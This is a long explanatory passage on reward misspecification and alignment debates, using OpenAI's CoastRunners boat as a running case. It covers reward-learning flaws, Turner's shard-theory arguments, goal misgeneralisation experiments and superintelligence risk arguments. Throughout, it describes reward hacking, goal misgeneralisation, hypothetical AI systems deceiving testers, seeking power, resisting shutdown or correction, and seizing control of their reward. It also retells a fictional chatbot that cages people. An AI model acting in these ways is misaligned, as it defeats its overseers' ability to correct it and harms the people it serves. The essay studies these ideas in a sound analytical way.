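Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that human judgements can also mislead a predictor when nobody makes a mistake. People choosing between clips think ahead, so they prefer a clip that ends with the player near the key, because the key opens the door. The standard method assumes that people care only about what happens within the clip, so it attaches reward to being near the key. Christiano and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2017 and thought it useful. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, their robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the predictor also rewarded the steps leading up to that reward.

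Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can end. Their example has three states. In a waiting state, nothing happens for a long time. It leads to a halfway state that costs 1 point, and from there the agent can move on to a goal worth a large prize, after which it has to wait again. Let the prize be 100 points and the wait 1,000 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 points every 1,002 steps, or about 0.1 a step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the halfway state 5 points for being on the way to the goal. An agent that stops there collects 5 points a step from the predictor, about fifty times what it would get by going on. In truth it loses a point every step, which is the worst result possible. (Potential-based shaping avoids this, because it takes the reward back when the agent stops making progress.)

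They prove that, when the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, even a slight mixture of means and ends produces this outcome in their example. They haven't proved it for other environments, and they expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real ones. Instead, they offer two warning signs: a valuable state that the agent can't revisit often, and a promising but worthless state where it can stay. They find both in a 2018 experiment with learned rewards on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game.

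Marklund and colleagues list the boat and the circling bicycle as earlier cases of the same error, treating a means as an end. They repeat the version of the boat story in which researchers rewarded the targets to encourage racing, but the boat is an example of the error no matter who put the targets there.

They imagine a practical case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from their transcripts might value each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming, the program could then earn the most reward by asking for one-minute successes forever. They grant that the company would notice and fix this, but the program might then settle on some other intermediate step and need another fix. They would prefer a method that doesn't depend on someone spotting each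 failure.

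## Did the boat want points?

Researchers who study proxies treat a trained agent as maximizing reward, and they rarely have to decide whether the agent is seeking it. OpenAI's post about the boat described the agent as if it were, saying it was "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". On a different reading, training gave the boat steering habits because those habits had brought points, and the points themselves never mattered to the boat. A third possibility, between these two, is that the boat learned to pursue the targets, whether or not hitting them earned points.

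A boat that sought points and a boat with a habit of turning left in the lagoon would both have circled there. If the game's makers had moved the points elsewhere, the first would have followed them and the second would have kept turning left. The difference also matters for reward tampering, because an agent that seeks reward has a reason to tamper with the score counter and an agent with steering habits doesn't.

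### What a reward does to a policy

In policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ computes the probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the weights in whichever direction raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. For a single decision with reward $R(a)$,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a).$$

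The rewards don't depend on the weights, so the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a),$$

because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The last expression is an average over the actions the agent actually takes, so the algorithm can estimate it by acting and seeing what happens. For a whole episode it becomes

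$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, G_t\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. (With discounting, this common form is only approximately the gradient.) Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992, and the widely used PPO is a modified version of it.

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely in that situation. Training multiplies this change by the return, so a large return produces a large change.

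Suppose a boat at the mouth of the lagoon can turn in or go on, and turns in with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single weight. Turning in brings a return of 30 points and going on brings 20. The weight starts at 0, so $p$ is one half, and the algorithm multiplies each change by a step size of 0.01. If the boat turns in, the weight rises by $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 30 = 0.15$, raising $p$ to about 54 percent. If it goes on, the weight falls by 0.10, lowering $p$ to about 47.5 percent. Either action becomes more likely after the boat takes it, since both bring points, but turning in changes the weight more, so $p$ tends to climb over many attempts.

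The 30 and the 20 affect only how much training changes the weight. If somebody stopped training and switched off the points, the weight would stay the same and the boat would steer as before.

The algorithm optimised the boat for points, but it doesn't follow that the boat itself was optimising for them. The update formula doesn't rule that out, though. If a network contained a computation that looked for ways to get points and acted on them, and this worked, the update would strengthen that computation along with everything else that had helped.

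OpenAI never named its algorithm, so the boat may not have learned this way. Other methods, such as the Rainbow algorithm that DeepMind tried on its grid, pick the action with the highest estimated return. A boat trained like that would choose every action by predicting points, which sounds much more like wanting them. But the weights that produce the prediction are also frozen after training. If the targets then stopped giving points, the boat would still predict points when it saw them and steer at them.

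### Could the boat see its score?

An agent can hardly seek something it cannot detect. In Universe, the score may have reached the CoastRunners agent in two ways, as a number used in training and as digits in the image. OpenAI did not say what image the agent received, and researchers often crop or shrink game screens before feeding them to a network, which can easily make small digits unreadable.

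Even legible digits would have been of little use for steering, which depends on where the targets are and when they will come back. A running total of 4,000 or 5,000 points shows neither, so training would have done little to make the steering depend on the counter. Reacting to a *rising* score would also require some memory, or several frames at once, because a single frame shows only the total.

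If the boat could not see the score digits, "the boat wanted points" can only mean that it aimed at things that had come with points during training. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the boat wanted the targets. Anyone who predicts that it would have tried to tamper with the counter needs a different argument.

### Turner's argument

The best-known case against the "wanting" reading is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, where the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward.

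It isn't obvious how to apply this to the boat. If the task is the race, the boat looks like a reward optimiser, because it took reward without completing the task, and did so consistently enough for OpenAI to report an average. If the task is what the boat had learned to do, which was hitting targets, the test would be whether it chose points over targets when it could have only one, and nobody ran that test. Turner's pizza corresponds to the targets. The designers had the race in mind, but the algorithm had never strengthened any behaviour for finishing it.

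He thinks trained agents won't primarily optimise for reward. When a person eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". Few of those thoughts are about reward. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", learning would strengthen that thought too, and the person might in time come to care about reward for its own sake. But receiving reward doesn't by itself create such thoughts.

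Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" already implies something pleasant that one would want. Suppose somebody trains a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a button each time it succeeds, and the robot later works out that the button changes its network. Training has strengthened its rubbish-related computations, and if the robot pressed the button, it would become a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. An agent that understood this and cared about tidiness would keep away from the button. Turner thinks this is roughly why people who know what a drug would do to them usually don't try it.

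Turner rejects the objection that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selection for reward is also selection for whatever comes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. This is a good argument against treating reward-seeking as the default. It doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, and Turner says the selection argument would be too weak even if its conclusion were true.

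Another objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the best policy. In value iteration, for instance, a high reward in one state raises the estimated value of the neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, until all the estimates settle. Turner points out that if such a theorem applied to people, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually send everyone travelling towards it. The theorems assume that the agent tries everything or already knows the whole environment, and a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. This reply is weaker for a boat in a browser game than for a robot, since a boat that catches fire can start again, but exploring by random steering is still far from trying everything.

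Turner also claims that a reward function shouldn't be read as a statement of how good each outcome is. He describes it as a schedule for strengthening certain behaviour. Shaping rewards, which he mentions as the clearest exception to the usual view, illustrate this. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, so they add nothing to a description of what the designer prefers. Designers use them because they change what the agent learns first.

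### What he took back or left open

Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. In November 2022 he noted that this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and he narrowed the claim: reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The policy-gradient update raises the probability of the chosen action by changing any weights that affect that probability, including weights that had little to do with the choice. So it could in principle build up a reward-seeking computation that hadn't produced the action. Turner still thinks that networks most easily learn to extend what they already do, the way someone who runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears.

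In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which agents learn a policy without building a model of their environment to plan with. He had said from the start that he hadn't tried to analyse reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, which is how today's systems learn. He expects intelligent agents to have some secondary, weaker interest in reward, as many people do.

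Turner concedes that if an agent trains on many unlike tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own narrow skills, while all of them strengthen any computation concerned with reward in general. He adds that other general motives would benefit equally. But by this reasoning, an agent trained on all the Universe games would be more likely to seek reward than a boat trained on one of them.

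A commenter on Turner's essay agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted that they would fall short in the particular ways Turner expected. Others objected that he had left out the systems most likely to matter.

### Systems that plan

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible moves. Given enough time, the search reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine who won, and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. One critic of Turner's view argued that such a system clearly optimises its reward and that the network only stores past search results. As evidence, the critic cited similar programs that give up territory when they are ahead. Their reward counts only winning, so they trade a larger margin for a safer win, which a program pursuing a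 stand-in such as captured pieces wouldn't do.

The defence is that real searches stop long before the end of the game and rely on learned estimates, so most of the system's strength doesn't come from searching over the reward itself. The critic answered that the estimates also derive from the reward, and that the system corrects them as it goes. The two sides disagree about how much of a planner's behaviour must trace back directly to reward before the planner counts as seeking reward. The critic seems right about planners with an accurate model and a lot of time.

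None of this applies to the boat unless the agent steering it planned its moves, and OpenAI gave no sign that any Universe agent had a model of a Flash game to plan with.

Another critic argued that, whatever a trained policy seeks, the engineers who design learning algorithms are certainly trying to build systems that get high reward, and they keep the designs that do. This critic predicted, without offering an experiment, that an algorithm like Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model, would produce something closer to a reward maximiser in a maze than a less ambitious algorithm would. The reply was that this pressure from engineers is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. OpenAI's benchmark of racing games is a small example of that pressure. Ranking learning systems by their scores would have favoured the ones that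 found the lagoon, without showing why they stayed there.

Some who share Turner's doubts blame the way the boat gathered its data. The boat learned online, from its own play, so each change in its steering changed what it experienced next. On this view, an offline learner, which works from a fixed record of earlier play, copes much better with a faulty reward. That may be true in general, but it doesn't fully explain CoastRunners, since circling scored more points than finishing, and an algorithm doesn't need to be unstable to find the higher-scoring option. An offline learner trained on recordings of people racing would be protected mostly because the recordings contained no circling.

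### Would the habit last?

The most detailed argument about the boat's motives took place in the online debate of 2022. That June, in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) had attacked a common picture of advanced AI as a "wrapper-mind", a general problem-solving ability that serves one fixed goal in every situation. Nostalgebraist held that human abilities look more like tools that can serve many goals and don't need a single goal directing them.

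Another researcher then wrote a defence, which argued that training makes small corrections, each pushing the agent towards whatever would have scored better. A few habits are enough in a simple environment, but no fixed set of habits will do well everywhere in a varied one that keeps producing new situations. The only agent that needs no further correction there is one that works out what scores well and pursues it. Where resources are short, any other goal wastes some of them, so training removes the other goals. The researcher granted that real training would only approximate this.

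The opponent answered that an agent with quite different goals could behave identically in training if it were clever enough to see that it had to, and that selecting on behaviour could never distinguish the two. An agent could also avoid correction if it stopped exploring. The defender claimed that sufficiently varied training would determine the goal, but the opponent objected that "sufficiently" seemed to mean "until it works".

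Asked for a concrete example, the opponent offered the boat. Early in training it accidentally makes a circle in the lagoon. The circle earns points, which makes circling more likely, which keeps the boat from reaching the finish line often enough to learn that finishing is worth anything. So the agent's own behaviour does some of the selecting, because the algorithm can learn only from what the agent does. (Another example was a chess program retrained to expose its king. It has already learned to protect the king, so it never does the thing that would earn the new reward, and the new reward has no effect.)

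This effect can be strong. Suppose, as before, that a skilled boat would earn 200 points by finishing, but a beginner that continues past the lagoon usually crashes and gets 5, while turning in earns 30. At first the update correctly favours turning in. In the formula for a two-way choice, the average push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so once the boat turns in 99 percent of the time, the push in either direction is about a twenty-fifth of what it was at the start. The boat now practises racing only once in a hundred attempts and may never earn the 200 points.

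The defender's answer is easier to follow in the imaginary version they had in mind, where only winning brings reward. They first thought the actual game worked that way, and when they learned that it rewarded hitting objects, they wondered what else anybody had expected to happen. In the imaginary version, suppose the boat picks up a habit of making one circle before it races. It still sometimes wins, and the win strengthens everything the boat did on the way, including the circle. But habits that don't serve the reward stay crude or fade. Nothing rewards a better circle, and any variation that shortens the circle wins sooner, so training shortens it until it disappears.

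Whether useless habits fade depends on how much they reduce the reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 per second used before, a prize of 100 points after 60 seconds is worth about 54.7 at the start. A six-second circle on the way brings that down to 51.5. Training therefore pushes steadily against circling, but the push is only about 6 percent of the prize, and it shrinks as the habit becomes fixed. With no discounting, no time limit and no rivals to beat, circling doesn't reduce the reward, so there is no push against it. The defender is right that training pushes against useless habits in most realistic cases. The opponent seems right that they fade slowly, because a habit stays in the weights until something overwrites it, and real training stops well before everything useless is gone.

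They then discussed whether a boat could get better at circling without being rewarded for it. A network with memory might practise within an episode, making each circle a little neater, and if it then won, training would strengthen the practised circles. The defender objected that racing would improve both within and across episodes, while circling could improve only within them and would fall further behind. The opponent conceded that in a game with a reward only at the end, a boat that never stopped circling would never improve its circles across episodes. The defender in turn said they would have to reconsider their view and move towards shard theory if agents could easily learn to improve by their own standards in this way.

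Both sides treated this as a thought experiment. The opponent remarked that the real CoastRunners agent wasn't nearly sophisticated enough to practise its circles or to want artful ones. Neither side gives much reason to think that the actual boat sought points. The defender's argument needs a varied, difficult environment full of unfamiliar situations, but CoastRunners was a single course on which one good habit was enough.

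### Right reward, wrong goal

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation can show that an agent has learned a wrong goal even though its reward was correct. The boat can't show this, because its reward was flawed.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Agents ignored the coin much less often if the researchers had placed it randomly in even a small share of the training levels.

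An agent that fell into the first pit on an unfamiliar level would show only that it couldn't cope with the change. These agents could still play the new levels well, but they headed for the wrong place. The same researchers found similar behaviour in a maze, where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner during training and the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another game, only opening chests brought reward, and agents trained with fewer keys than chests collected far more keys than they could use when keys were plentiful.

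CoinRun partly supports Turner. The reward function gave reward for coins, and training selected for reward over a very large number of attempts, yet the resulting agent ran past the coin. As with his red object, selecting for reward amounted to selecting for something else, in this case reaching the end of the level. CoinRun is weaker evidence about what the agent wanted. An agent that sought reward, and had learned that rewards come at the end of the level, would also have run past the coin, so a wrong goal and a wrong belief about where the reward is can look the same from outside.

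A DeepMind experiment from the same year comes closer to separating them. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the new partner and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with an agent that primarily seeks reward, unless it hadn't learned to change its plan during an episode.

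### A test for the boat

OpenAI's evidence about CoastRunners is a description, a video and some scores, all from the game the agent had trained on. Good scores there are expected whether or not the boat wanted points. The detail that most suggests purpose is that the boat timed its turns to meet the targets as they reappeared, but training would have produced the same timing in a boat that always circled at one speed, by adjusting that speed. The crashes and fires are slightly more informative. The boat kept scoring after being knocked about, so it was probably responding to something on the screen rather than playing back a fixed sequence of turns. It is unclear whether it was responding to the targets or to the shape of the lagoon.

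Researchers could test whether the boat wanted points by changing the game after training, with the weights frozen so that the boat couldn't learn the new arrangement.

| Change to the game | If the boat seeks points | If it seeks targets | If it has a habit of circling there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the targets to another part of the course | Goes to the targets | Goes to the targets | Circles in the empty lagoon |
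| Leave the targets but stop awarding points for them | Leaves once the score stops rising | Keeps hitting them | Keeps circling |
| Also award more points for crossing an empty stretch of water | Stays there after crossing it by chance | Goes back to the targets | Goes back to the lagoon |

Moving the targets would distinguish a habit from a goal, but it wouldn't show whether the goal was points or targets. To find that out, the experimenter has to break the link between points and targets, as in the other two rows. Those tests also need an agent that can see the score and remember what it was a moment ago. Otherwise, even a boat that sought points couldn't notice that they had stopped, and its staying in the lagoon would be no evidence against the "wanting" reading.

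A few precautions follow from CoinRun. If the boat hits the bank as soon as the targets move, the experimenter learns nothing about its goals, so the change should be small enough that the boat can still steer well. The experimenter should also train several boats from different random starting weights, since one might learn to head for the lagoon and another for the targets. A second group should train with the targets in varying places. If those boats follow the targets and the first group doesn't, the first group's "goal" came largely from how little its course varied.

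Flash is obsolete, so running this test in CoastRunners itself would be awkward. DeepMind's boat race on a grid would be good enough to start with, since moving the four arrows or adding a visible score would take little work.

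## Does the boat tell us anything about far more capable systems?

Moving the targets in CoastRunners would show what one small agent had learned in one game. Theorists of superintelligence want to know about systems that nobody has built, so whatever they take from the boat is an extrapolation. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares and Joseph Carlsmith each argue for parts of it. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

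1. The objectives people give AI systems leave out some of what people care about.
2. The more strongly a system optimises an objective, the more likely it is to find a solution its designers did not foresee.
3. When designers block one bad solution, the system turns to the next best one, which may be just as bad.
4. In a highly capable system, some of these solutions would be disastrous and hard to reverse.

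If all four hold, the builders of a very capable system can't rely on finding and fixing faults one by one, as Peter Whidden did when his Pokémon agent stopped to watch the water. The argument also assumes that the system will pursue the objective its designers gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption, which changes how much the boat matters to them.

### Ideas older than the boat

Bostrom described the pattern two years before OpenAI published its post. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he called it perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. If the goal is to make people smile, the system might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers try to fix this by changing the goal to making people happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres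 of their brains.

Yudkowsky named two parts of the pattern in articles for Arbital, an online reference site. An unforeseen maximum is a way to score higher on an objective than anything the designers had in mind. A nearest unblocked strategy is what a system turns to after its designers penalise a bad solution, often a close variant that the penalty doesn't quite cover. Circling in the lagoon was an unforeseen maximum, since it scored higher than finishing the race. OpenAI reported no attempt to patch the game, so nobody knows what the boat's nearest unblocked strategy would have been.

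In the invented scores used earlier, circling for 300 seconds earns 1,500 points and racing earns 200. Suppose the designers switch off the points in the lagoon, and the boat then earns 900 by going back and forth over two targets in a channel. They block the channel, and it finds a third spot worth 400. If they block that too and the best remaining trick earns 150, the boat races. The number of patches needed depends on how many tricks outscore the intended behaviour. A small browser game probably has few. The premise about patches is alarming only if a powerful system acting in the world has a great many available.

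Both terms are part of a view of AI as a program that maximises a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, did much to spread this view. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of one of his talks, he dismisses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because "what we need is a utility function".

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as MIRI's director, Soares (2017) illustrated the idea with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares imagines the broom as a program that gives a full cauldron a high score and picks actions with a high expected score. The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. It also gives the broom no reason to stop.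 If the program calculates a 99.9 percent probability that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare effort to raise that probability slightly.

Suppose the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, and another bucket would raise its confidence that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The bucket adds 0.0009 to the expected score and a wet floor subtracts nothing, so the broom fetches the bucket. A penalty of 0.001 per bucket would have stopped it, but only if Mickey had thought of the floor beforehand. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values. The boat's crashes and fires look like a mild case of this, because the score in CoastRunners didn't depend on them.

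Soares doesn't mention the boat, although he published the talk four months after OpenAI's post. His real example is a circuit. Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit didn't use the capacitor on the chip. Its tracks acted as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back. This example probably suited him better than the boat because the circuit relied on a physical effect that Bird and Layzell hadn't counted as part of the problem, whereas anyone who looked at the lagoon could have worked out that circling would score well. The algorithm was weak and searched a small space, so the example can't show what a stronger one would find.

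In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk from the year before, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, predicted that edge cases would become more common and more hazardous as more capable systems search wider ranges of solutions than people consider. Her examples were tiny, gigantic and toxic sandwiches, which all count as sandwiches. She tentatively suggested making a system refuse anything near the edge of a concept, though it would then reject some good sandwiches.

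### How much of the argument rests on the boat?

| Premise | What the boat shows | What else the premise needs |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives are incomplete | A plausible score left out the race itself | Reasons to expect the same of objectives that designers choose with care |
| Stronger optimisation finds unforeseen solutions | An ordinary algorithm found one | Weaker and stronger agents compared on the same task |
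| Patches leave the next loophole open | Nothing, since OpenAI reported no patch | One task followed through many repairs |
| Bad solutions can be disastrous and hard to reverse | Nothing, since anyone could restart the game | An account of how a system could cause lasting harm |

Pan and colleagues have provided some of the evidence about stronger agents, and their results are mixed. Theorists rely almost entirely on argument to support the premise about disaster.

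Carlsmith makes the most careful version of that argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asks readers to imagine an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People might die, but the fault wouldn't threaten humanity's future. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. Carlsmith worries about systems that plan, understand their situation and have faulty objectives, because gaining power helps with almost any objective. Such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off or corrected.

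He treats this as an empirical hypothesis and lists it as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. A system might make plans to pursue a bad objective but never consider seizing power, if training had discouraged such plans. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at over 10 percent. CoastRunners has no bearing on those estimates, because the agent could only steer and had no use for power.

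### Would a clever system know what people meant?

One objection is to the premise about incomplete objectives. The CoastRunners agent received pixels and points, and nobody told it that the game was a race. But an AI able to outwit humanity would have to understand people very well, so it would surely know that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want to be killed to make them. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he ridiculed the idea of an AI clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request.

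Theorists reply that the danger doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding people. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the system with the electrodes might know perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal was to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Carlsmith imagines people training a group of sophisticated agents to collect bananas in a setting where the agents have to understand human beings. The agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever they get bananas for it, but still care only about bananas. Soares says that a system can store a lot of information about human concepts in its model of the world without any of it changing the system's objective.

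This reply defeats the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't show that understanding is useless to designers. Carlsmith imagines future methods that would make a system pursue any objective people can state in English, with a charitable reading of the words. He warns that describing alignment as writing down everything people value can make the difficulty look specific to one method. If designers could use a system's own grasp of their intentions, an objective could leave out a great deal without causing harm. The boat gives no evidence about whether they could, because it had no grasp of anyone's intentions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* refers to goals that agents can't "misinterpret", but the boat was given no instruction that it could misinterpret.

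### Can designers keep patching?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the premise about patches in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the company Mechanize and wrote the essay in reply to critics who say their work will help destroy the world. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by building a version, watching what went wrong and adjusting the next one. Barnett and his co-founders say the same process worked for language models. OpenAI had no single solution to alignment, but it released models, saw problems and patched them, and its models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

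Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list on MIRI's website of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He thinks that problems may disappear after a first patch and return when the system is more intelligent, and that many won't appear at all in systems weak enough to be safe. His example is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its programmers. With no other information, he assumes this problem shows up about as early as the average one, so around half of the problems of superintelligence would appear later.

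The figure of one half comes from the supposition, not from data. The record that Barnett and colleagues cite is also limited, because a company can only patch faults that its users or testers notice. The record is evidence against the simplest version of the premise, in which every patch just replaces one fault with another, but it provides little evidence about faults that a system conceals or that require more ability than GPT-5 had. Carlsmith's concession that such failures are generally easy to fix in weak systems is consistent with both views.

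### One chance or many?

Yudkowsky relies mostly on the premise about irreversible disaster. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could try as often as they liked. In *AGI Ruin* he claims they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters so much to Soares. Suppose a system has 20 faults and testing has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. If the designers can repair the system after release, the one or two faults they missed are a nuisance. If any missed fault would be fatal, the designers will probably fail. Soares compares the situation to launching a space probe. Engineers can correct its software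 from Earth, but only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs corrections all work. He therefore wants alignment researchers to be as careful as NASA, which has had three teams write the same program separately and used the majority result when the versions disagreed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary caution about deployment would stop a badly aligned system long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an AI system would first have to prove reliable where less was at stake, and that one that took commands too literally would fail there. They imagine a robot sent out to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, and would never get as far as giving it a factory.

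The boat is a good example for people who think developers will catch such faults before they do harm. OpenAI found the problem in an internal benchmark, the fault did no damage, and no one considered letting the agent steer a real boat. Many cases on the master list are similar, but the list can include only cases that somebody noticed.

The theorists reply that early tests are informative only if a system behaves in them as it will later. Even the self-copying programs on the master list behaved differently in tests, though the researcher found out. A system that understood it was being tested might be much harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor consider detecting that kind of deception another engineering problem.

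Their argument also requires companies to wait for the results of tests. Scott Alexander, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls critics in about 2005 saying that nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet. He finds that claim laughable now that AIs do use it. Internet access isn't control of a power station, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept his point and keep their view about high-stakes uses. But the example suggests that people will relax precautions once a technology is useful.

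Barnett and his co-founders object to the idea that humanity gets only a single try. They see a long range of abilities between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft falls within that range, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the range too, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however fast they grew. Barnett and his co-founders answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them easier to tame.

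Alexander takes the danger of AI seriously but also objects to the book's sudden change from safe to dangerous. In its main story, an AI called Sable becomes much more intelligent when its makers run it on all their processors at once. He calls this an extra assumption that the book doesn't justify, and that happens to produce the single decisive moment Yudkowsky and Soares expect. He finds a gradual story more plausible, in which many competing systems improve over years and companies hand them control because it is profitable. That would give the companies some warning, though he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to waste it.

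Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about faults like the boat's, which anyone watching would notice right away. The premise about disaster holds only if faults stay hidden until a system is powerful, or if owners see the warnings and carry on. The boat's misplaced cluster of targets has nothing to do with either.

### When the right reward isn't enough

The boat did what its reward function rewarded, but Yudkowsky thinks designers of advanced systems can't expect even that. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that training a system hard on an exact and correct objective doesn't make the system adopt that objective. His main evidence, which Turner also cites, is that evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. Getting a system to adopt the right objective is the problem researchers call inner alignment. CoastRunners was a failure of outer alignment, because the objective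 itself was wrong.

The idea wasn't new in 2022. Soares had used birth control as an example in his talk at Google, and Carlsmith had put the boat in a section on "problems with proxies" and goal misgeneralisation in another on "problems with search". Carlsmith's example of goal misgeneralisation is an AI that learns to look for the green arrows marking the exits of its training mazes instead of the exits. He suggests this could happen often because a goal like "find the arrow" may be simpler to learn than the intended one, or bring quicker feedback. Many unrelated goals would also give a system that understood its situation a reason to behave well in training. He says how often such failures happen is an open empirical question, while Yudkowsky is far more certain.

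Yudkowsky expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good intentions, because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. If the boat misjudges when a target will reappear, it misses the target and loses points, so training improves its timing. If it pursues targets instead of trying to finish the race, it loses no points, so more training on that score won't correct it. Yudkowsky expects training to leave wrong goals uncorrected even when the reward is correct, as long as the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour in training.

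He doesn't think it would help if a system did come to care about reward itself. The system could fool the people who give the reward, and a powerful one would have a motive to seize control of the reward. So he considers a wrong reward function, the fault that made the boat famous, one difficulty among many and not the worst.

In their 2025 book, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, Yudkowsky and Soares tell several stories about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent, locks people in cages and forces them to chat all day and say how delighted they are. This resembles the boat's behavior on a larger scale, because Mink does exactly what its training measured. Yudkowsky and Soares call this version a stupid toy example and don't believe things would go so simply. In the other stories, Mink's goal has drifted. In one it prefers artificial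 conversation partners to people, in another it prefers strings of nonsense that set off its sense of a good chat, and in a third it prefers angry partners, for no reason anybody could have predicted.

Barnett and his co-founders argue against the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, whose roughly three billion letters hold far less information than a brain's connections, of which there are at least a hundred trillion. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think this is more like how a person learns than like evolution, and they argue that upbringing has fairly predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

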